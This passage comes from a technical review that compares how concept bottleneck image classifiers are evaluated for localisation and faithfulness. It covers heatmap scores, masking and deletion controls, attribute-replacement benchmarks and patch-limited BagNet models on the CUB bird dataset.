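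Maps can get a moderate score even if they are wrong in the same way every time. If the map for "striped wing" always covers the whole bird, the averaged vectors will all describe whole birds and resemble one another. Alshami and colleagues think something like this happened, since the maps they show are often too broad. A low score is easier to interpret. On 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, SALF-CBM's built-in maps had a coherence of 0.16, the lowest of five models that learn without concept labels.

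### One model, several scores

The plain CBM's energy on CUB was 0.280 with Grad-CAM and 0.652 with Guided Grad-CAM. The higher score is no more trustworthy, because Guided Grad-CAM's maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector.

A ranking could still be useful if every heatmap method put the models in the same order. Alshami and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. On CUB, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM agreed moderately, at 0.54, but each had a correlation of −0.03 with Input×Gradient. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM agreed closely, at 0.94, while Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient had a correlation of −0.37. With only six models and such close scores, a small difference in scores can change the order. Still, a claim that one of these designs localises better than another needs to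 name the heatmap method.

The choice of heatmap method also affects the risk score that Alshami and colleagues use for correcting a model's concepts. The score combines the energy with two other measures, and a rise in energy lowers the risk by the same amount. Switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM would lower the plain CBM's risk score by 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 3, without any change to the model. They acknowledge that the scores depend on the heatmaps, but argue that weak localisation isn't an artefact of one method because localisation scores stay low with all three. This argument is convincing for the two datasets with part masks, but less so for CUB.

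### Why ProtoCBM fell behind

In November 2026, Yan and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' score to compare twelve earlier CBMs with their own EA-CBM, and got a very different ranking. ProtoCBM scored 27.6 on CUB, about half the score of an ordinary CBM trained sequentially. SL-CBM, which Zhang and colleagues had designed to improve locality, scored even lower. The main comparison used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP's image encoder, a large vision transformer, and Yan and colleagues repeated it with a convolutional version, RN50.

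| Model | CUB score, ViT-L/14 | CUB score, RN50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| CEM | 47.2 | 42.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6 | 40.7 |
| SL-CBM | 24.3 | 29.2 |

Differences in how the two groups ran the test may explain ProtoCBM's low score. Poor training is an unlikely cause, because with ViT-L/14 ProtoCBM classified 85.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.7% for the sequential CBM.

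The comparison depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. Yan and colleagues used Grad-CAM for every model, including ProtoCBM, but it doesn't suit them all equally well. Each ProtoCBM prototype keeps only its best-matching location. Grad-CAM loses that position when it averages the gradients, so its map can peak where no prototype matched. Grad-CAM is also incomplete for SL-CBM, whose concept scores depend partly on a summary vector of the whole image. A map over the patches leaves out that vector's contribution.

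The heatmaps also came from different layers. The sequential CBM reads only the transformer's summary vector, which doesn't depend on the patch vectors that come out of the last block, so Yan and colleagues drew its heatmap from the patch vectors that go into that block. For ProtoCBM and SL-CBM on CUB, they used the patch vectors that come out. They did the same for a version of EA-CBM trained without any marked regions, which scored only 17.8. The three models measured at the output have little else in common besides their low scores, so the layer may matter more than the design.

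Outlier vectors in the background, like those Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, could explain the result of Yan and colleagues' comparison. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a known artefact and filters them out of CLIP's maps before using the maps to locate concepts. The trustworthiness score depends on the single highest value, so one abnormally long vector in the sky is enough to move the box off the bird. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the comparison.

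The cropping fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues cut away most of the background, leaving little of it for a peak to land on, while Yan and colleagues kept the central square of the whole photograph. A CUB bird covers about 12% of its photograph and the box covers 16% of the image, so when a peak is near the middle of the bird, the box often includes parts at both ends. The larger box therefore makes hits easier for any model whose peaks are on the bird, but not for one whose peaks are often in the background. This may be why the sequential CBM scored 56.2 when none of Huang and colleagues' plain CBMs scored above 26.2.

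With RN50, Yan and colleagues took every heatmap from the same stage of the network, and ProtoCBM scored slightly higher than the sequential CBM on CUB. This would be expected if the layer or the transformer's outliers had held ProtoCBM back, but the switch to RN50 changed both at once. ProtoCBM also didn't regain its old lead of around 40 points, and it still trailed the sequential CBM by 4 to 21 points on the other five datasets with marked regions, so the use of Grad-CAM probably accounts for some of the difference.

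For CUB, both studies counted a hit only when the box contained the labelled point. For the other datasets, Yan and colleagues counted a hit whenever the box touched the marked region, which favours large regions. On PACO-LVIS, a collection of everyday objects with part masks, the sequential CBM's hit rate was 34.4% for parts that cover less than 1% of the image and 88.0% for those that cover more than 20%. On the face photographs of CelebA, a label-free CBM scored 91.3 even though it was much worse at predicting the concepts than the CBMs trained on concept labels. The faces are large and centred, so a box in the middle touches the eyes, nose and mouth at once. Yan and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on how often the heatmap's peak is inside the region.

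### What a hit or a miss can mean

Labelled parts mark where a person would expect to find the evidence for a concept, so all of these scores measure plausibility. The mixing and local networks from the theory section show that a plausible map can be far from faithful. Their identical scores depend mostly on the bird's head, yet the mixing network's map for "striped wing" has 1.0 of its 1.2 units of heat on the wing, an energy of 0.83, and its peak is there too. The local network's map correctly shows where the score comes from, but its energy is only 0.17 and it would fail both tests.

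Yan and colleagues' results include a real case of this. When they trained each concept's weights to match the features found in its marked region, the CUB score rose from 17.8 to 96.5. They then compared erasing the part from photographs with erasing a similar area elsewhere on the bird. Erasing the part lowered the concept score more in 66.3% of cases before this training and in 67.4% after. The training moved the heatmaps almost entirely onto the right parts but barely increased how much the concept scores depended on those parts.

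A heatmap that misses the labelled part is just as ambiguous. The concept score may depend on some other region, or the heatmap may be wrong about a model that uses the right one. The label can also be wrong, because CUB's class-level labels mark a concept as present even when the part is hidden, in which case no location is correct. If several heatmap methods agree, the model is more likely to be at fault, but the methods share some weaknesses, such as reliance on gradients.

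Kazmierczak and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing the concept scores without any heatmap. Many CBMs use CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase as the concept score. For a part that a class normally has, they compared photographs of that class with the part visible, photographs of the same class without it, and photographs of another class that lacks the part. On CUB the average similarities were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73, respectively. The score varied with the class of bird but was no higher when the part was visible. In repeated random samples, the same-class photographs without the part had a higher average than those with it about half the time on CUB, and 40% of the time on ImageNet and on a set of monument photographs. With a concept score like this, a heatmap centred on the beak would count as a hit in every test above but would still give the wrong reason for the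 score.

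## Tests that remove or replace parts of the image

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared bird photographs that show a given part with ones that don't, but two photographs usually differ in other ways. Editing a single photograph avoids this problem. If a researcher paints over the wing and runs the model again, any change in the "striped wing" score must come from the edit.

However, the edit removes the stripes but also adds an odd patch of paint, which might disturb the network wherever it is placed. A control edit separates the two effects by painting over an equal area elsewhere on the bird. Suppose painting over the wing lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3, and painting over the breast lowers it to 0.35. Most of the drop then comes from general damage to the picture, and only 0.05 is specific to the wing. Yan and colleagues train a model with such edits, using other labelled parts of similar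 size and copies of the edited part's outline moved elsewhere on the object as controls.

### Measures of locality

Raman and colleagues test whether a concept score depends only on the concept's own region. They use three measures, all based on concept scores between 0 and 1.

Locality leakage is the largest change that edits outside the region can cause. It has nothing to do with the leakage of class information through the bottleneck. For an image x and the score cⱼ of concept j,

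locality leakage = average over j of the maximum of |cⱼ(x′) − cⱼ(x)|

where x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region of concept j. A search guided by gradients looks for the worst x′.

The swap measure ("locality intervention" in the paper) uses the same formula but takes x′ from real images in the dataset that have the same label for concept j. This avoids unnatural pictures, but it's a weak test of locality. A model that recognised every species and looked up each one's class-level labels would give "striped wing" the same score in all photographs with that label. Its swap measure would be zero, the best possible value, even if it never used the wing. Conversely, two photographs of striped wings may get different scores because the wings themselves look different.

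The masking measure covers part of the image with a constant colour and averages the absolute change in the score. Relevant masking covers the concept's region, and irrelevant masking covers other concepts' regions that don't overlap with it. A local predictor's score should change under relevant masking but not under irrelevant masking.

### Shapes without shortcuts

The first experiments used synthetic pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. Each position had two concepts, "is triangle" and "is square". The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position could not help a model predict the concepts at another.

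Raman and colleagues trained convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers. All of them reached perfect accuracy, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Leakage rose with depth even when the number of parameters or the receptive field was held constant. It did not rise with depth in fully connected networks, where a single layer of 15 units had a locality leakage of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for three layers of that width.

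A predictor can have high locality leakage even if irrelevant pixels barely affect its output in ordinary pictures. Suppose it relies mainly on the wing but also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 5,000 background pixels. If these pixels vary randomly and independently by about 0.1, their effects mostly cancel out and shift the logit by about 0.07. But changing each background pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by 5, enough to take a probability from 0.08 to 0.92.

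The search can also produce extreme images, since the formula doesn't limit how much the pixels can change. Raman and colleagues therefore repeated it with a penalty on the distance from the original image. Locality leakage fell as the penalty grew, but they still found lightly edited images with leakage near 1, so high leakage doesn't require an extreme image. The search doesn't show how the model scores unedited images, and the masking results are more informative about those.

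| Model on synthetic shapes | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, 7 layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

The seven-layer CBM has the worst possible locality leakage but behaves almost ideally under masking. Ideally, hiding a triangle lowers "is triangle" from 1 to 0 and leaves "is square" at 0, an average change of 0.5. The CEM and ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, have lower locality leakage, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend such models. But masking the wrong shape changes their scores almost as much as masking the right one, so by this test they are much less local than the plain CBM.

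### Masking birds and everyday objects

In CUB images, Raman and colleagues blacked out pixels up to 30% of the image width from a part's labelled point, except those closer to another part. In COCO images, where the concepts were ten kinds of object, they blacked out the object's labelled bounding box.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM, 7 layers | 0.113 | 0.107 |
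| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM, 7 layers | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, it hardly matters which part the mask covers. Raman and colleagues also stress that the changes are small, and conclude that a model can predict a concept almost as well with its part hidden. But the changes look small partly because about four in five of the CUB labels used here are "absent", and hiding the wing shouldn't change the score of an absent wing concept. Even a perfectly local model that predicted "absent" whenever the part was hidden would have a relevant masking value of only about 0.2, and the plain CBM's 0.113 is more than half of that. The clear evidence of a problem is the irrelevant masking value, which should be near zero but is 0.107.

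Averaging absolute changes hides whether the score rose or fell. If masking the wing always lowered the "striped wing" score, while masking the breast raised and lowered it equally often, the two averages could still be equal. Yan and colleagues instead distinguish drops from rises.

The CUB result held up when Raman and colleagues changed the mask. Filling the masked area with the training set's average pixel values gave similar numbers. Masking the belly affected belly concepts no more than concepts for the back or forehead. They also tried masks of different sizes over the tail, and even large ones had little effect on tail predictions made with at least 75% confidence. They suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from the chest, the kind of shortcut their theorem on correlated concepts describes.

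### Changing the training

The swap measure fell as the training data became more varied. Raman and colleagues kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in the training set. With half the combinations, the measure fell to 0.06 on the eight-shape pictures and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But removing a combination also removes its images, so the experiment changes both the variety and the amount of data. With class-level labels, each species has only one combination, so keeping a quarter of the combinations means training on about a quarter of the species. The improvement could come simply from training on more species.

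None of three other changes to the training brought locality leakage below 0.6 without a loss of accuracy. Stopping early didn't help, because every model trained long enough to be perfectly accurate had leakage of at least 0.9. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it to 0.5 but reduced accuracy. With adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately misleading pictures, leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9.

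### Deletion without a control

Huang and colleagues open their paper with a picture of a bird for which a plain CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%. After they removed the head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%. The Grad-CAM map had highlighted the bird's underpart, so both the map and the deletion indicate that the forehead mattered little. To check whether the underpart mattered, they would have had to remove that as well. One picture also can't show how common the problem is.

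Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) deleted parts on a larger scale in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They drew boxes around parts in 300 images from each of three datasets and around lesions in 100 photographs of skin disease. For each concept that the language model GPT-4o labeled as present, they set the pixels in that concept's box to zero and measured how much of the concept score remained.

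They compared a label-free CBM with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label concepts in the training images, and with their own model, LCBM. LCBM learns a typical feature vector for each concept, using CLIP to estimate which concepts fit each patch. Its concept predictor is then trained to rely on the patches whose features resemble that vector.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
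|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet animals | 93.6% | 98.7% | 88.4% |
| Skin disease | 80.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |

LCBM's scores fall the most, but on CUB the concept usually still counts as present. The reported ratios and differences imply that LCBM's average score dropped from about 0.85 to 0.68 and the label-free CBM's from about 0.86 to 0.75, all above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

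Deleting part of the image is a fairer test of LCBM than checking where its Grad-CAM maps fall. One of LCBM's training losses acts on a map with the same formula as Grad-CAM, except for the final step that removes negative values, so a well-placed Grad-CAM map is partly a direct result of training. The two tests can also disagree. On the skin photographs, the Grad-CAM regions included the labelled point slightly more often for the label-free CBM than for LCBM (86.6% against 84.6%), but deleting the lesion lowered LCBM's scores much more than the label-free CBM's.

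Jeon and colleagues describe no control deletion, so LCBM may simply be more sensitive to black rectangles than the label-free CBM. This is plausible because they trained LCBM's whole image network along with the concepts, whereas the label-free CBM learned only linear layers on top of a finished network. The masking results on CUB show that a deletion without a control can mislead. The plain CBM's relevant masking value alone could be taken as evidence that the model depends on the right part, but its irrelevant masking value shows that covering some other part has almost the same effect.

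### Replacing one attribute

A researcher can also change a part instead of hiding it and check whether the score changes accordingly. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, with 38,400 synthetic pictures of 33 CUB species. Each picture has one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

These pictures are hard to generate. When Bader and colleagues prompted the image generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. They then generated two pictures together from the same starting noise, one of the blue jay with a yellow crown and one of a bird that FLUX could easily generate with a yellow crown. At each step the generator predicts what noise to remove, and the method averaged the two predictions only where they were similar. It loosened this link as the pictures took shape and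 discarded the second picture at the end.

A vision-language model then checked each result, and Bader and colleagues kept the best 50 of 500 pictures for each pairing of species and attribute. Volunteers checked a sample for each attribute. When asked which attribute a picture showed, they chose the new one 94.0% of the time.

The benchmark has two scores. S+ is the share of pictures in which the model predicts the new attribute, and S− is the share in which it correctly predicts that the old one is absent. The table shows S+ next to 100% − S−, which is how often the model still predicts the old attribute.

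| Study | Model | Reports new attribute | Still reports old attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bader and colleagues | Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Bader and colleagues | Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Bader and colleagues | CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Bader and colleagues | Independent CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Bader and colleagues | Joint CBM, per-image labels | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Alshami and colleagues | Plain CBM | 28.3% | 38.8% |
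| Alshami and colleagues | CEM | 32.6% | 47.7% |

Across the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested, S+ was between 28% and 34%. The model answers yes or no for each concept, so the chance level is 50%. Every CBM in both studies scored below that.

A score below 50% may only mean that the model learned to predict "absent" when uncertain, since most CUB labels are "absent". One CBM with a separate network for each concept predicted the new attribute in 0.39% of images and the old one in none.

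Comparing the two columns avoids this problem. A model that guessed without using the image would report the new and old attributes equally often, whatever its overall tendency to predict "absent". All six models in CBM-Bench reported the old attribute more often (39% to 50%) than the new one. Their scores therefore reflect what is normal for the species more than what the image shows. Per-image labels seem to weaken this effect. With them, the independent CBM reported the new attribute slightly more often than the old one.

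The CEM looked much better than the other models in the first study but not in the second. The second study's CEM was better trained. Its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 96%, compared with 81% for the first study's CEM, so it may have learned the class-level labels more thoroughly.

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar vision-language models, which many label-free CBMs rely on. The models had to choose among all the options for an attribute, such as every crown colour, so chance accuracy was 9.3%. The best model identified the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as expected by chance.

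The synthetic style could explain some of the errors. Bader and colleagues tried to limit this by using only species that a CUB-trained classifier always recognised in generated pictures. However, they compare the results with scores for real photographs. Generated birds with their normal attributes would have been a better control. Still, a general weakness on synthetic pictures wouldn't explain why the errors tend towards the attribute the species normally has.

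### Objections to unnatural images

A network trained on photographs of whole birds has never seen one with a part blacked out, so its response may be a poor guide to how it processes normal photographs. Blacking out a white wing also removes evidence for "white wing" but may add evidence for "black wing". *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) raises similar problems with deleting concepts inside a network and rejects deletion tests as unreliable. Alshami and colleagues chose SUB over masking because masking can introduce artifacts.

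*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several remedies that researchers have tried. ROAR retrains the model on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD fills the hole with estimated content. Its designers found that the shape of the hole can reveal the class, since a wing-shaped hole still shows the outline of a wing.

Both remedies have drawbacks for CBMs. Retraining tests whether a new model can predict the concept from the rest of the image. It usually can on CUB, but this doesn't show what the original model used. Filling the removed region with an image generator risks putting the stripes back, because the generator may also have learned to associate them with this species. FLUX made a similar error when it did not produce the yellow crown specified in its prompt.

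Comparing against a control edit is a simpler answer, since both edits are about equally unnatural. The comparison could still fail if black areas disturbed the network enough to hide any real difference between parts. This didn't happen with the synthetic shapes, where masking the relevant shape changed the seven-layer CBM's score by 0.500 and masking an irrelevant one changed it by 0.052. On COCO the difference was smaller but still visible. The SUB results point to the same problem without masks, so the CUB finding is unlikely to be merely an effect of black patches.

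### When the inference is sound

A birdwatcher who sees a crow with its tail behind a branch will assume that the tail is black. A model may be equally reasonable in inferring tail colour from the body. CUB assigns concept labels by class, so a model has to make this inference to match the label when the tail is hidden.

Raman and colleagues reply that such a score can be accurate but no longer explains the prediction and is less robust to changes elsewhere in the image. If both "white chest" and "white tail" come from the chest, a user reading the class head's sum will see two pieces of evidence when the model used only one. The inference also fails for a bird with an unusual tail, which is when a separate tail score would be useful.

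The inference is therefore acceptable if the score is meant to estimate the probable colour of the bird's tail, but not if it is meant to describe what is visible in the picture. The masking tests measure only whether the score describes what is visible, so they can't show that a model is bad at estimating the probable colour.

### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

The deletion tests above removed labelled parts, so they tested the models and not their heatmaps. To test a heatmap, a researcher deletes the region it marks as hottest and checks whether the concept score falls more than after a control deletion. This test doesn't require labelled parts, and it works even if the hottest region isn't where a person would expect.

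The mixing and local networks from the theory section, which have identical scores but opposite maps, show how the check works.

| Network | Hottest region | Drop when deleted | Drop for the other region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Wing | 0.1 | 0.5 | Heatmap fails |
| Local | Head | 0.5 | 0.1 | Heatmap passes |

This reverses the verdict of the comparison with labelled parts.

Researchers often extend the check to a whole ranking of pixels. In the deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked pixels first and track how quickly the output falls. In the insertion test, they start with a blank image and add the highest-ranked pixels back first. *Saliency-R1* (2026) runs both tests on a vision-language model and measures the output after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. For a CBM, the output to track is the concept score, preferably before the sigmoid flattens it.

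Insertion can find evidence that deletion misses. If either of two striped wings is enough for a high score, deleting one has no effect, but adding one back to a blank image may restore the score. However, the blank image is even less natural than one with a hole.

The control largely determines how demanding the check is. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* compares its deletions with the same number of random deletions. In a bird photograph, a random control would be too easy to beat. Most random pixels would fall on the background, so a map that highlighted the wrong part of the bird could still pass. A better control is to delete an equal area of the bird that the map does not highlight.

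This matters especially for DOT-CBM's inversion heatmaps, because its saliency prior puts most of the heat on the bird for every concept. A fair test would delete the brightest patches for "striped wing" and, as a control, equally salient patches that are dark for that concept. If both deletions lowered the concept score equally, the heatmap would show where the bird is but not where the evidence for a striped wing is.

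## Experiments that limit how much of the image each concept can see

Deleting a region tests whether a score depends on it, but in an ordinary network the evidence could be anywhere in the photograph. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of CUB that includes a CBM built to compute each concept score from one small square of the photograph, so a reader knows exactly which pixels produced the score. The audit measures how accurate the model remains under this restriction and whether each square lies on the right part of the bird.

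### How much the labels can explain

Class-level labels and the workers' per-image labels disagree on nearly one image–concept pair in five. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported a concept that the species' list marks as absent, for example because the photograph shows a female and most of the others show males. In the rest, the worker did not report a concept that the species normally has, often because the part was hidden. Only about one class-level label in five is "present", so workers contradict roughly a third of the "present" labels but only about one in seven of the "absent" ones. Bader and colleagues found an even weaker match for 17 attributes, with workers confirming a class-level "present" in only 57.5% of images.

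According to Saralajew and colleagues, a concept predictor that reported only what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. Five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues trained on CUB reached 95% or 96%, which suggests that they predict concepts from the look of the species even when the part is hidden. The 82% isn't a strict limit, because the workers' mistakes also count as disagreements. CBMs trained on per-image labels in the audit matched those labels on 80% of pairs but the class-level labels on 84%. Training may have averaged out some of the workers' errors, or the models may have learned what is typical of each species.

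The audit also tested how well concepts alone identify a species, by giving classifiers the workers' answers for the 112 concepts instead of a photograph. The best of three types, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Keeping only the answers that workers marked as certain lowered this to about 25%, because it discarded too much information. Class-level labels would be useless for this test because each species has its own fixed list, which a classifier could use to look up the species.

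CBMs with more than 70% accuracy on CUB must therefore use information that the workers' yes-or-no answers don't contain. Some of this information may be legitimate, since a score for "red crown" can reflect the exact shade of red. Some may come from cues to the species that are unrelated to the named concept. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a "reference band", not a ceiling. They don't give its width, but they count 25% and 43% as inside it. The 37% figure is precise enough to show that 70% needs an explanation, but not to interpret smaller differences.

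### A score that comes from one patch

The audit's model uses a BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). Brendel and Bethge replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 ones, which don't widen the receptive field. Each feature vector in the last grid therefore depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The number in a BagNet's name is this width.

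The original BagNets score every class at every patch and average the results, so their heatmaps add up exactly to the class score. This is true of any model with average pooling and a linear head, but in BagNets each term is also computed from a known set of pixels. On ImageNet, their top five predictions included the right class 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches.

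The evidence could be located exactly, but it wasn't always what a person would expect. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, they often found fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

Saralajew and colleagues cropped each CUB photograph around the bird and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. In their BagNet-33 model, neighbouring patches are 8 pixels apart. For each concept, the model uses a separate set of weights to turn each patch's features into a vector, then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and a learned concept vector. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity over all patches, so it lies between −1 and 1.

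Tracing a score back to the photograph takes only arithmetic. If the winning patch is in column 10 and row 5 of the grid, counting from zero, its centre is at

(16 + 8 × 10, 16 + 8 × 5) = (96, 56)

and it covers pixels 80 to 112 across and 40 to 72 down. Changing any other pixel has no effect on the score unless it makes another patch match better. ProtoCBM and the locality-aware model of Jeon and colleagues use training terms to encourage concepts to depend on the right region, whereas a BagNet's structure guarantees the limit on each patch.

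### Shrinking the patch

Saralajew and colleagues trained the concept predictors on class-level concept labels only, so the species labels had no direct influence on the concept scores. They then fitted a linear classifier to the scores to measure how much information the scores contain about the species. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that a photograph with a concept gets a higher score than one without it, which would be 50% for guessing.

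| Network | Patch as share of image | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 16% |

Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from beyond a local patch. The species accuracy with BagNet-33 is close to the 37.5% that the workers' answers support.

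Some of the loss must come from removing real evidence for the concept as well as shortcuts, because a 33-pixel patch is often too small to show the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs along it. The AUC fell by nearly 10 points between ResNet50 and BagNet-33, which suggests that the concept scores got worse by more than their accuracy shows. BagNet-9's results are even harder to interpret because about four in five labels are "absent", so always predicting "absent" would beat its 76.2% concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the receptive field.

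The audit lists three other ways for class information to enter concept scores. One is using the same features for every concept, but replacing the separate sets of weights with a shared one reduced species accuracy, from 72% to 65% with ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with BagNet-33. Concept accuracy fell by 13 points with both. This is probably a side effect of scoring by cosine. A single vector can't point towards both "yellow wing" and "striped wing" unless the two concept vectors are nearly the same, so concepts in the same patch compete.

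The length of the feature vector is another factor. A standard CBM computes a concept's score by multiplying the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. In a standard CBM, the product of the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. A long feature vector could push many concept scores to extremes at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 removed this effect, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. All the models in the table use cosines, so the sweep doesn't measure how much vector length contributes to the accuracy of stronger CBMs.

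The third is joint training, in which errors in naming the species also change the concept scores. With BagNet-33, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so small patches don't stop the concept scores from becoming species detectors. Ramachandram found a milder trade-off in the model with attention for each body part. Species accuracy rose from 77.1% with sequential training to 89.0% with joint training, while the AUC for concepts fell from 77.9% to 75.7%. Joint training also placed the attention on the right part more often (70.8% of cases, up from 64.2%), so it doesn't always make localisation worse.

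### The head in place of other parts

The BagNet-33 model can be used to check where each concept's evidence lies without choosing an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues compared the centre of the winning patch with the labelled position of the part. They counted a hit if the two were less than 0.15 of the image's width apart, or about 34 pixels. They trained one version on class-level labels and another on per-image labels, without using the part positions for either.

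| Body region | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, the model found the right place for most head concepts but usually not for concepts about other parts. Its score of 0.01 on tails is worse than a random point would get, since a circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image. Saralajew and colleagues found that the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head. For example, many of the patches with the highest scores for "yellow wing" showed the head.

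Training on class-level labels encourages a model to predict concepts from the head, even when they describe other parts of the bird. Suppose every woodpecker photograph is labeled "striped wing", even when the wing is hidden. A patch on the red crown predicts that label whenever the head is visible, while a patch on the wing can predict it only when the stripes are visible. The head is also one of the most distinctive parts of a bird, so a model that takes its best patch can use the head to predict almost every concept listed for the species. This is an example of the shortcut in the theorem by Raman and colleagues, in which some concepts are enough to predict another. Limiting the patch size prevents the model from combining the head with the rest of the bird, but the model can still use the head alone.

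Per-image labels weaken the shortcut because the label can change when the wing is hidden. The hit rate for heads was 4.4 times the hit rate for bodies when the model was trained with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times with per-image labels. The hit rates for tails and legs stayed close to that of a random point.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as "white belly" and "white throat". It checked whether the winning patch was closer to the concept's own part than to the other part. The result was 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with per-image labels, where 0.5 is chance. Even with per-image labels, then, the model was poor at telling two similarly coloured parts apart.

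The version trained on per-image labels located concepts better but made weaker predictions. Its concept accuracy was 74.8%, measured against those labels, and its scores identified only 25% of the species. The location test covers only concepts that the worker reported with reasonable certainty and the model also predicted, with the part visible, so it misses false positives. The two versions also contributed different sets of cases, about 68,000 and 77,000.

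Ramachandram limited each concept by body part instead of patch size. The model computes 12 vectors, one for each part, and a fixed list determines which vector a concept can use, so "black wing" can use only the wing vector. Training used per-image labels and gave less weight to uncertain answers. Without extra guidance on part positions, the strongest attention was rarely at the right part. The list doesn't restrict which pixels influence a concept, because the wing vector is a weighted average of patches and the list doesn't force the weights to be high on the wing. The patches come from a transformer, so they may also contain information from elsewhere in the image.

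### Covering the part

For each concept present in an image, Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part that the concept describes and measured how far the concept score fell. As controls, they blurred an unrelated part or a random area. They ran the test on the BagNet-33 model and on a CEM, both trained on class-level labels. The last column shows how often blurring the concept's own part changed the predicted species.

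| Model | Own part | Unrelated part | Random area | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The BagNet-33 model's scores clearly respond to what is in the photograph, but blurring an unrelated part had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the part a concept describes. The effect of blurring the described part averaged 0.437 but varied widely. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. These results agree with the location test, which uses a different method.

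The CEM's concept scores hardly changed, but its species prediction changed in almost one in five cases. A user comparing the scores before and after the blur would find almost no reason for the new prediction. This can happen because the vectors that a CEM's class head receives can change while the displayed probabilities stay the same.

The drop of 0.034 may understate the change inside the CEM, because the sigmoid flattens changes in probabilities close to 1. The comparison with the controls is more informative. Blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by 0.031, so almost none of the 0.034 drop was specific to the correct part.

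The two rows aren't directly comparable because the CEM used a smaller network, ResNet18, and photographs that were not cropped around the bird, and its scores have a different range. Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare each model only with its own controls. They also note that the audit covers one dataset with 112 concepts and doesn't test every combination of design choices. It also didn't test corrections by users, so it doesn't show how often a correction makes a prediction worse because the concept score came from the wrong part.

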